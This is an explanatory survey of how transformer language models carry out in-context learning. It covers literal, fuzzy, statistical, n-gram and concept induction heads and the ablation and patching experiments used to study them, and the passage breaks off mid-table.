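# Mechanisms of In-Context Learning Beyond Literal Copying

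## In-context learning and the literal induction head

In-context learning is an improvement in a language model's performance that comes from the text in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything that precedes it. Given a few worked examples of a task, it often continues the task correctly. This ability drew wide attention in 2020 with GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could translate text or add small numbers after a handful of examples.

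Take this prompt:

> hot → cold, up → down, big →

The pairs "hot → cold" and "up → down" are demonstrations, and "big" is the query, the final input that the model must answer. A competent model continues with "small". That word appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model cannot produce it by copying a token. It must infer the task, "give the opposite", from the two pairs and apply it to a word that neither pair contains.

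The first detailed account of what happens inside the network nonetheless describes copying. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed very small networks at the AI company Anthropic and found components that they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads might produce most in-context learning in large models too. These heads now need the qualifier *literal*, because researchers have since described related heads that match meanings or abstract roles.

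### Inside a transformer

These networks are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "Ralph" with a space in front may be a single token, while without the space it may split into "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

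Between input and output, each position has a running vector called the residual stream. Layers do not replace this vector. They add to it:

> stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what any one component contributed, or take that contribution out and see what changes.

Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. Each layer has many heads working in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues stressed that where a head attends is separable from what it moves. The head computes a search vector qₜ from the stream at the current position t (called a query in the literature, but unrelated to the query in a prompt) and a key kₛ at every position s up to and including t. The attention weight on position s is proportional to exp(qₜ · kₛ / √d), where d is the length of these vectors, and the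 weights add up to one. A position whose key fits the search vector well can therefore take almost all the weight. The head then takes a weighted average of the streams at the attended positions, transforms it with separate matrices that determine what is moved, and adds the result to the stream at position t. The transformation may carry over a token's identity, or only its gender or tense.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately and move no information between positions. They expand the vector at each position, apply a nonlinear function and compress the result. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe MLPs as transforming features and often retrieving facts. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but Elhage and colleagues left them out of their small models because they had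 made little progress in understanding MLPs. The best-understood induction heads are therefore in networks that have no MLPs.

### The induction circuit

Consider the sequence A B C A B, where each letter stands for any token. The pattern suggests C as the next token. In a two-layer model with attention only, two heads cooperate to predict it:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before. It adds a record of that token to the stream. At position 3 the stream now holds both "this is C" and "the token before this was B".
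2. At position 5, where the current token is B, the *induction head* in the second layer computes a search vector that fits the record "the token before this was B". The key at position 3 matches.
3. The induction head attends to position 3 and carries the identity of the token there, C, to position 5.
4. The addition to the stream at position 5 raises the logit of C.

The induction head searches for the current token, but each key describes the token one place earlier, so the head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence. A single layer cannot do this in a standard transformer because its attention scores depend only on the current token and the attended token, not on what came before the attended token. One-layer models instead rely on fixed associations learned in training, of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, then C is more likely". The two-layer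 circuit works for any A, B and C.

Wiring varies between models. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different route, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the previous copy and the induction head moves one step on from it. Tracing weights is also much harder in large models with MLPs. They therefore defined an induction head by behaviour, with a two-part test on repeated sequences of random tokens:

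- *Prefix matching*: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- *Copying*: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To compute the prefix-matching score, Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured the share of a head's attention that went to the positions induction predicts. The copying score compares how much the head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises all the others. Random tokens make the test strict because the model can't use what it learned about which words go together. Both scores are necessary because, in models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the attended token.

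Heads that match prefixes are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found top prefix-matching scores between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

On the antonym prompt, a literal induction head would make wrong answers more likely. If each word and each arrow is one token, the current token is the last arrow. The earlier arrows were followed by "cold" and "down", so the head would raise the probability of those two words. Matching a longer sequence would not help, because "big →" does not appear earlier in the prompt. If induction explains the answer "small", it must be a looser form of induction.

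### Two measures of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for two quantities, and some disagreements about mechanism come down to which one a study measured.

*Few-shot accuracy* is how often the model answers the query correctly after several demonstrations. To measure it for antonyms, an experimenter would build many prompts like the one above with different words and count the correct answers. Olsson and colleagues trace this conception of in-context learning to the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues.

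*Token-loss difference* requires no task. The loss on a token, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a lower loss means a better prediction. Loss tends to fall along a text because later tokens have more context behind them. Following work by Kaplan and colleagues on scaling laws, Olsson and colleagues compared the average loss at the 500th and 50th tokens of ordinary text. After training, the average loss was about 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, which means the model gave a typical 500th token roughly one and a half times the probability it gave a typical 50th. The two positions are arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

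The token-loss difference includes every way that context can help, such as a recurring name or the subject of the text. A two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters score almost the same, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. The score is therefore not a good measure of ability at tasks. In the small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that are not induction heads increased measured in-context learning, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction leaves more errors for context to correct.

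Two measures of in-context learning, later-token prediction and few-shot performance, can depend more heavily on different components of the same network. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gained layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. In both, once the experimenters had disabled enough heads, losing induction heads hurt later-token prediction more than losing function vector heads, which convey a demonstrated task. Losing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more.

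### Ablation and activation patching

A head that scores well on the two-part test might still do nothing of importance on real text. To find out, researchers intervene.

Ablation disables a component and measures how the model's performance changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider this slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Olsson and colleagues used a variant that zeroes a head's output but keeps all attention patterns as they were in the intact model, so the ablation doesn't change where later heads attend.

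In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models demonstrations of serial recall, repeating a list in order. Removing heads with high induction scores hurt performance more than removing random heads as a control, so the damage was not just the effect of losing any head.

Ablation can understate a head's importance when other heads take over its work; Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these "backup heads" compensated for about 70% of what was lost. It can also overstate a head's importance when removing the head disrupts later MLP layers that rely only on their input staying within a certain range. Even a large effect does not show that a component is the only mechanism. In *Reading Without a Reader*, disabling the top induction head in the model Pythia-70M changed a synthetic copying score by 1.41, but disabling the MLP in the same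 layer changed it by 2.16. The paper therefore concludes only that induction circuits are causally involved in in-context learning, not that attention matters more than the MLP.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. The experimenter saves an internal activation from the model's run on one prompt and inserts it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Ablating a component might change this answer because the component represents that the text is English, or that the sentence is about a place. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so a shift from "Rome" towards "Paris" identifies the components that process information about the landmark.

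The same method can isolate a task. Pair the antonym prompt with one that demonstrates repetition: "hot → hot, up → up, big →". The query is the same and only the task differs. If an activation from the antonym run moves the answer in the repetition run from "big" towards "small", that activation carries information about the task. A common way to state the effect is

> effect = M(normal run) − M(patched run)

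where M might be the logit of "small" minus the logit of "big".

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Putting an activation from the working run into the altered run tests whether it is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Putting an activation from the altered run into the working run tests whether the original activation was *necessary*. The answers often differ. If two heads must both work, restoring one alone does not restore the behaviour, but spoiling either one breaks it. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one restores the behaviour, and spoiling only one does not break it. Conclusions about which parts of a model are important can also differ considerably depending on the metric or the way the prompt is corrupted, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

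### The majority hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. Their hypothesis includes circuits of the same or a similar kind that complete patterns from items that are similar rather than identical. They showed a few heads in a large model that do this and also pass the test for literal copying. They defined in-context learning as the difference in loss between late and early tokens, so even a full confirmation of the hypothesis would leave few-shot accuracy partly unexplained.

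The evidence came from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations. Some were attention-only models with one to six layers, others had the same depths but included MLPs, and a full-scale series ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A few models used a modified form of attention. The team saved copies of each model during training and tracked how its heads and losses changed.

The models went through an abrupt change early in training, which the paper calls a phase change. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the token-loss difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, showed none of this. The change in behaviour also looked like induction. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became much better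 at completing "Dursley" after its first appearance. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed each earlier "Mrs".

Induction heads and in-context learning may develop at the same time because they share a cause. One plausible cause, suggested by Olsson and colleagues, is that the network first learns to combine heads across layers at this point, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible together. The timing is less precise for the full-scale models, which had only 14 or 15 saved checkpoints each. The in-context learning score stays steady at 0.4 nats after the change, but the mechanism behind it could still shift later.

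To get beyond timing, they altered the architecture. In "smeared key" models each head can blend the key at a position with the key one place earlier:

> new keyⱼ = σ(α) · keyⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · keyⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that the model learns for each head, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. The blend replaces the previous-token head, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than usual. Barez and colleagues point out that this tests whether forming the circuit causes the ability to develop, which ablating a trained model cannot test. They also report later work in controlled settings where many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and the sum of their effects produced the sharp transition. A sudden jump in the total effect is therefore weak evidence that any single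 head formed suddenly.

Ablation gave the firmest results. In small attention-only models, almost all of the token-loss difference appeared to come from induction heads. In these models the logits are close to a plain sum of contributions from each head, which makes ablation easy to interpret. With MLPs in the network that no longer holds, and for the full-scale models the team ran no ablations at all, partly because of the computing cost. Their own grading of the evidence follows the same line:

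| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The bottom right cell is the one that matters for the models people use, and its evidence consists of correlation and the resemblance between small and large models. Olsson and colleagues themselves thought the most serious alternative was that large models have room for other combinations of heads, which form during the same phase change and together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

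They also connected the result to a worry in AI safety that in-context learning might rest on a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process with an internal objective. They reported no evidence of one, but they designed their experiments to study induction heads, not to detect an optimizer.

In-context learning may be pattern completion, in which the network finds earlier cases that resemble the current one and continues in the same way. It may instead involve inner search, in which the network generates candidates, scores them against an objective and chooses by score. The prompt that ends in "big →" rules out literal copying as a full explanation, but a mechanism can go beyond literal copying without using search.

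## Fuzzy induction: matching similar items instead of identical tokens

A literal induction head completes [A][B] … [A] with [B]. Fuzzy induction loosens both halves of that rule:

> [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* ≈ A and B\* ≈ B

The starred items appear earlier in the prompt, and "≈" means that two items are similar in some representation inside the model, even if their tokens differ. If A\* and A are the same word in English and French, and so are B\* and B, the rule translates a sentence word by word. Olsson and colleagues had this looser operation in mind when they proposed that induction might produce most in-context learning in large models.

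### A weighted average of earlier continuations

They also describe it as an "in-context nearest neighbor" algorithm. A nearest-neighbour method keeps a set of past cases, finds those most like the new case, and predicts the outcome that they had. For an attention head the past cases are pairs in the prompt, an item Aₛ and the item Bₛ that followed it. Given a current item A, the head's output is

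> output = Σₛ wₛ · v(Bₛ), with wₛ = exp(sim(A, Aₛ)) / Σᵣ exp(sim(A, Aᵣ))

Here sim is a similarity score and v(Bₛ) is the information the head copies about Bₛ. This is ordinary attention, as in the literal circuit, except that near matches also get some weight. If the score is high for identical tokens and very low for everything else, the formula reduces to literal induction.

Consider again the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →". Assume that earlier layers have passed the word before each arrow along, so that the head can compare "big" with "hot" and "up". Let the similarity scores be 2 for "hot", which like "big" describes a property of things, and 0 for "up". The weights are then

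> e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88 for "cold" and e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.12 for "down"

So the head promotes "cold". Other similarity scores would change the mixture of "cold" and "down", but none would add "small". More demonstrations help only a little. With "huge → tiny" in the prompt, the head would promote "tiny", which is closer but still the opposite of a different word.

Fuzzy matching alone is therefore enough when the right answer is already in the prompt, as when sorting items under a few repeated labels. It can also come close when similar inputs have similar outputs. But producing "small" requires turning B\* into B, and the weighted average has no step that does this. The head might copy something about "cold" that is more abstract than its identity, such as its being the opposite of the previous word, and later layers might apply that relation to "big". In that case, fuzzy matching only identifies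 the task, and the later layers compute the answer.

### Three heads in a large model

Olsson and colleagues looked for fuzzy matching in their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and picked out three heads as examples. They count all three as induction heads by the test on repeated random tokens, although the scores differ a good deal:

| Head | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
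|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The literal head predicts repeats of "Dursley" and "a small son" in the opening of *Harry Potter* by attending to the earlier occurrence of each.

The prompt for the translation head contained one sentence about a temple in English, then in French, then in German. At each word of a translation, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose translation comes next. Word order varies between the languages, so the attended position jumps back and forth instead of moving steadily forward as it would for a literal copying head. Even when the head attends to the matching word, it doesn't always raise the logit of the correct translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers have to process the head's output, which fits its low copying score.

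It is debatable whether a score of 0.20 should count against the label. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) treats a high prefix-matching score as sufficient, based on an experiment in which Bansal and colleagues removed heads in ascending order of copying score. Total copying capacity fell almost linearly from the first removals, which suggests that nearly all heads copy to some degree.

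The pattern-matching head faced an artificial classification task. Each line named a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, then a label for the combination:

- month and animal: 0
- month and fruit: 1
- color and animal: 2
- color and fruit: 3

A line might read "June grape: 1" or "purple frog: 2". At the colon, the head should attend to an earlier line of the same category, whose label is the right answer. Over a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on correct positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there, since the four categories were equally likely. The head also often passed over lines that shared a word but belonged to the wrong category. On "January bird", for example, it attended mainly to "April fish", which is in the same category, and not to "grey bird", which shares the word "bird".

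Olsson and colleagues offer two explanations for why one head would do both literal and abstract matching. The head may run one general algorithm that has literal copying as a special case, just as translating English into English repeats the text. Or the head may copy literally when it reads the residual stream directly, and match abstractly when it reads what earlier layers have written there. If those layers represent an English word and its French equivalent with nearly the same vector, a head that compares vectors will match them. In this second explanation, the head is no more sophisticated than a literal one, because the earlier layers produce the abstraction.

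Olsson and colleagues neither traced weights nor ran ablations for this model, so they grade the examples as only "plausibility" evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models and that they produce most of it. That grade seems right, because three selected heads show that fuzzy matching occurs, but not how common it is or how much the model depends on it.

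Fuzzy induction also appears in two-layer attention-only models, the very small models in which researchers understand induction best. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, described such models, whose induction heads copy with "some fuzzy matching of semantically similar tokens". Scherlis's team replaced an induction head's attention scores with an idealized version that attended only to the first token and to exact one-token matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would cause. Adding exact two-token matches recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

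### Counting many matches

The fuzzy rule counts similar items as matches, not just identical tokens. Literal copying is also limited when the same token has had several different successors. If A was followed by B four times and by C twice, a good predictor should give weight to both B and C.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, built a task that requires this. They trained small transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Every sequence came from a new chain with random transition probabilities, so the model could not store the probabilities in its weights and had to estimate them from the prompt. The best estimate is

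> P(next state is j, given current state i) = (cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i so far, Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of states. The 1 and the k come from the prior, under which all transition probabilities are equally likely. With three states, if i has had six successors and four of them were j, the estimate is 5/9, or about 0.56.

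Two-layer attention-only models made nearly optimal predictions. Their first layer attended to the previous token, and the second spread its attention over all the tokens that had followed the current state. Edelman and colleagues call this mechanism a *statistical induction head*. In the weighted average above, it gives every exact match the same weight, so it outputs the proportion of times each token had followed the current state.

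The models reached this solution in stages. They first gave every state equal probability, then used the overall frequency of each state and ignored the order. After a long plateau, they switched abruptly to counting transitions. One-layer models never made the switch. When the experimenters changed the training data so that overall frequencies carried no information, the models learned the full solution much faster, so the simpler strategy seems to have delayed the better one. The setting is narrow, since most experiments used two or three states. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also points out that the study assumed unlimited training data and did not test whether the models cope with a changed prior.

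### Longer and partial matches

A single token is often too little context to identify a useful precedent. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports attention heads that match more than one token. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings produced by one randomly generated automaton, a simple machine with 4 to 12 states. In each state, the automaton emits one of up to four symbols, and that symbol determines the next state. The model had to predict the next symbol in strings from automata that did not appear in training.

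In a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 each attended to the previous token. Together they gave every position a record of the two tokens before it. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the last two tokens. If the input ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had come after each earlier "nh". Akyürek and colleagues call this an *n-gram head*, after older n-gram language models, which predict a token from the few tokens before it. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar head that also accepts the two preceding symbols in reverse order.

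The automaton task has a bearing on whether in-context learning is pattern completion, because a model could in principle solve it in a different way, by working out the hidden machine and tracking its state. The layer 5 head did not appear to select tokens that came from the same state. Akyürek and colleagues also compared the predictions of a large transformer with those of other methods, using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap:

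| Compared with the large transformer | Distance |
|---|---|
| Small network that sees only n-gram frequencies from the prompt | 0.16 |
| Model that predicts from the last two tokens | 0.21 |
| Baum–Welch, a standard method for inferring the hidden machine | 0.31 |
| The true automaton | 0.36 |

The transformer's predictions were closer to those of pattern counting than to those of a method that reconstructs the automaton. But a separate classifier could detect from the transformer's hidden states whether two positions came from the same automaton state, and it did this better than with hidden states from other architectures. The hidden states therefore contain this information, though it may follow from the n-gram frequencies, and the classifier's success does not show that the transformer uses it.

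To test whether the operation helps with real language, Akyürek and colleagues added fixed n-gram heads to a transformer with 340 million parameters. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.96 to 15.82 (6.7%). In another architecture, heads that matched up to three tokens reduced perplexity by 2.6%, while heads that matched only one token reduced it by 0.7%, so longer matches help on ordinary text. The gain also suggests that models of this size do not learn the operation well by themselves, which is how Akyürek and colleagues interpret it.

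Long exact matches are rare, and a head that insisted on them would often find nothing. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that the induction circuit can fall back on partial matches. In their two-layer construction, the first layer records the last k tokens at each position. A single second-layer head then weights each earlier position by

> wₛ ∝ exp(sum of βᵢ over the places i where the two contexts agree)

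where βᵢ is a learned number for each place in the context. This is the fuzzy formula with similarity defined as overlap. Take k = 2 and β = 2 for both places. A full match has a relative weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6, a match in one place e² ≈ 7.4, and no match 1. If the prompt contains one full match followed by X, two half matches followed by Y and one mismatch followed by Z, the head gives X about 78%, Y 21% and Z 1%. As β grows, the partial matches lose their influence and the head returns to counting exact ones.

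A circuit could produce the "+1" in the Markov-chain estimate by using a special token at the start of the sequence to add a constant to every count. D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains with longer contexts and found that they used both mechanisms. These transformers matched or outperformed classical counting methods in settings where partial matches carry information.

A large language model shows a similar preference on natural prose. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examines attention in the open model Mistral-7B over 100 passages of 2,048 tokens. Positions just after a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as those after a one-token match, and matching three tokens raised it further. Far back in the text, however, attention went to the exact word. A partial match here means fewer identical tokens, which is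 a more modest kind of fuzziness than matching "hot" with "big".

### Heads that promote a related word

In all these cases the head promotes the token it attends to, or a mixture of such tokens. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) looks instead for heads that attend to one word and promote a related one. For example, a head attends to "pen" and raises the probability of "writing", because a pen is used for writing.

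They examined InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 384 attention heads, on 1,000 scientific abstracts with annotated relations such as "used for" and "part of". For each head they selected the cases where it attended strongly to the first word of a related pair and computed

> relation index = q(second word) / Σ q(t) over all earlier tokens t

where q(t) is the amount by which the head's output favours token t over the average earlier token, or zero if it does not favour it. An index of 1 would mean that the head promotes only the related word. For grammatical relations between a verb and its subject or object, some heads reached almost 0.3, while arbitrary pairs stayed below 0.1. For each of seven relations of meaning, between 5 and 15 heads stood out.

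The antonym prompt seems to need such a head, which could attend to "big" and promote "small". The experiment does not show this, because the index covers only words that have already appeared in the text. Entity names often span several tokens, so Ren and colleagues also replaced each name with a capital letter in the tests on meaning. The relation between two letters can come only from the passage, not from what the model knows about words.

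To connect these heads with few-shot learning, Ren and colleagues trained a 20-layer model from scratch and tested it on small classification tasks. After about 400 steps, the model began to answer in the right format, giving a number where the demonstrations had a number. Correct answers came later, at around 1,400 steps for classification and typically from 2,000 steps for judging relations. The relation index of some heads began to rise between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Copying scores had started to rise at 200 steps, but in some heads they fell again from step 1,000. This decline led Ren and colleagues to suggest that direct copying sometimes produces wrong answers.

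The evidence in "Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning" doesn't establish its conclusion that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. It consists of a coincidence in timing between the heads and in-context learning in one small model, where other heads showed a rising relation index from the start of training. A common cause could explain the coincidence, as it could for literal induction heads.

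### Does the label describe the head?

Most of the claims about large models depend on labelling heads as induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by a researcher who had spent six months on interpretability at Redwood Research, argues that this behaviour is weak evidence of what a head does on natural text. Random sequences have no grammar, meaning or topic, so repetition is almost the only thing in them that helps prediction. A head with a quite different function on natural text may therefore perform induction on them. The post also warns against assuming that a head with this label uses the two-layer circuit known from small models.

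The translation head is one of the post's examples, since its scores on random tokens would not reveal that it follows meaning across languages. Another comes from a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Four heads in that circuit score in the top 10% on both copying and prefix matching, but two of them affect the answer through other heads, which read their output later in the sentence. The label can also miss heads. In the discussion below the post, its author reports heads in the same model that depend heavily on distant context but have low induction scores.

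Still, Olsson and colleagues had a good reason to use random tokens. On natural text, a head that only attends to earlier words that would fit well in the next position can look like an induction head, and they wanted to exclude that possibility. The post itself accepts the scores as good signals for finding heads that process context, and as a starting point for studying them.

There is also some evidence that heads labeled induction heads do perform induction on natural sentences. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined heads in Llama-2-7B that earlier work had identified as the most important for induction. These heads attended sharply to the relevant position in sentences that repeat an item from a list, but not in control sentences. Their attention was strongest where the repeated passage matched the original word for word.

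This answers part of the objection, since the heads also perform induction outside random tokens. But they may do other things as well. Ablating a head removes all of its functions, so a drop in performance on natural text does not by itself show that the loss of matching and copying caused it.

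## Concept induction: copying a word's meaning

The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described attends from a word in one language to the matching word in another. But models process text as tokens, and a word and its translation rarely split into matching tokens. For example, a tokenizer might split the French "condensateur" into "cond", "ens" and "ateur", and the English "capacitor" into "cap" and "acitor". Once the model has written "cap", a head that translates token by token can't produce "acitor", because no French token corresponds to it. Fuzzy matching doesn't help much, because these fragments mean almost nothing by themselves. The model has to copy the meaning of the whole word and then spell it in English.

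Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, identified attention heads that seem to carry whole words in this way. They propose that models copy text by two parallel routes. Token induction heads, the literal induction heads of the earlier sections, copy one token at a time, while *concept induction heads* copy a word's meaning, however many tokens the word has.

The name "dual-route" comes from a theory in the psychology of reading, which holds that people recognize familiar words whole and sound out unfamiliar ones piece by piece. Brain injuries can damage one route and spare the other. People with deep dyslexia may read "canary" aloud as "parrot", while people with surface dyslexia cannot read a word without sounding it out. If language models also have two routes, disabling the heads responsible for one kind of copying should leave the other kind largely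 intact.

### Two copying scores

To find the heads, Feucht and colleagues used activation patching in four open models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They took one head's output from a run in which the model was copying and inserted it into a run on a different sequence. They then measured how far this raised the probability of the copied text:

> token copying score = P(next token, head patched) − P(next token, no patch)

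> concept copying score = P(token after next, head patched) − P(token after next, no patch)

They computed the first score on random tokens and the second on names and words that span several tokens. For example, a tokenizer may split "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". Either kind of head could raise the probability of "card", since both routes begin with that token. But only a head that carries the meaning of "cardinals" should make "inals" more likely one position later, because a head that carries only the identity of "card" has no information about "inals".

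A head might also pass this test by copying short runs of tokens without regard to meaning. To check, Feucht and colleagues measured the same effect on the second of two random tokens and found it was weaker. Mostly different heads score high on the two tests. The two scores are negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b.

Individual concept heads have tiny effects. The top one in Llama-2-7b scores 0.0011, or about a tenth of a percentage point of probability, and the next head scores roughly ten times lower. The scores are therefore useful for ranking heads, but showing that concept heads matter requires intervening on many of them together.

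### Where the heads attend

Token heads and concept heads both attend to the text that the model is copying, but to different places. When "cardinals" comes next, a token head attends to "card", the next token to copy, while a concept head attends to "inals", the end of the word.

A model has read a whole word only when it reaches the word's last token, and earlier work suggests that models assemble the word's meaning there. Feucht and colleagues illustrate this with a "concept lens", a matrix built from the concept heads' weights that extracts the information these heads would copy from any vector. When they apply it to the vector at "inals", the last token of "cardinals", it yields words about sports, Catholicism or birds, depending on the prompt. The token "inals" has none of these meanings by itself, so the vector must already represent the whole word in its context.

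The attention patterns are less clear-cut than in this example. Across all heads, attention to the end of a word correlates only loosely with the concept copying score, and a few heads in each model appear to copy both literal tokens and meanings.

### Disabling each route

The main ablation test uses vocabulary lists. A prompt gives ten numbered French words, then the English translations of the first nine, and the model must supply the tenth. Other versions ask for synonyms or antonyms, or for exact copies of English words or nonsense tokens. Feucht and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages over 1,024 documents.

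In Llama-2-7b, ablating the token heads and ablating the concept heads mainly impaired different tasks. Without its token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense, but its accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms fell much less. Removing the concept heads quickly lowered accuracy on those three tasks and left nonsense copying intact. Neither ablation had much effect on copying English words, which suggests that either set of heads is enough to copy a familiar word. Removing concept heads also did less harm to translation when the French words were single tokens, as expected if token heads can handle single-token words.

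Disabling token heads also changes how a model repeats ordinary prose. The intact Llama-2-7b reproduces a literary sentence word for word. With the top 32 token heads disabled, it still writes that the narrator has reread some comments and noticed borrowing light from a poet. But "in many cases" becomes "many times", the remark about enjoying the rereading disappears, and the mention of light moves to the end of the sentence. With its token heads disabled, Llama-3-8b similarly turns a Python loop that collects every second item of a list into a one-line expression with the same result. It is the only one of the four models whose rewritten code is still correct.

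These single examples show that paraphrase can happen, but not how often. Results on vocabulary lists were more mixed. With token heads disabled, Llama-3-8b repeated the words without their numbers and Llama-2-7b used them in sentences, while OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b repeated none of them.

Pythia fits the theory worst. Disabling its token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Its version of the literary sentence changed the meaning, so that the narrator now agreed that the comments were true. When the experimenters disabled only 16 heads and supplied a longer opening, its version stayed much closer to the original. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the ablation result. They note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for each of the other models, and suggest that its two routes may still be partly fused. OLMo-2-7b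 has the reverse overlap, with damage to nonsense copying when its concept heads are disabled. The cleanest evidence for two separate routes therefore comes from the two Llama models.

### When the routes disagree

For a familiar English word, both routes give the same answer. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where they give different answers. In one passage, a technician thought "he" had been having a bad day, and then a customer felt energetic because "she" had slept deeply. The next sentence is about the technician again, with a blank for the pronoun. Copying the most recent pronoun gives "she", while retrieving the technician together with his pronoun gives "he".

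"Concept" has a looser sense here, because the unit is an occupation and its pronoun instead of a word with several tokens. Trinley and colleagues identified heads for each route by patching between passages with the two sentences in different orders, then zeroed those heads' outputs. In OLMo-2-1B, removing 11 concept heads cut accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while removing 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 29 concept heads cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.30. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, accuracy fell only from 1.00 to 0.96, no more than when random heads were removed.

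Token copying was mostly spread over many heads with small effects. In OLMo-2-1B, lowering accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44 required removing 72 of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, removing a single token-copying head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90, and removing the token heads in Llama-3.1-8B also raised accuracy. This is good evidence of competition, because a head whose removal improves the answer must have been pushing the model towards the wrong pronoun. The ablations used only 50 examples per route, all built from templates, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact figures.

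### Patching between languages

Ablation shows that a model needs its concept heads to translate, but it doesn't show what those heads contribute. They might supply the word, the output language or the instruction to translate, and losing any of these would lead to a wrong answer.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, developed a patching design that can tell these apart. One prompt asks for "book" to be translated from German to Italian, and another for "lemon" from French to Chinese. Each includes five demonstrations. The experimenters copied the residual stream at the last position of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. In Llama 2 7B the answer depended on the layer:

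| Layer patched | Answer to the second prompt |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as without a patch |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

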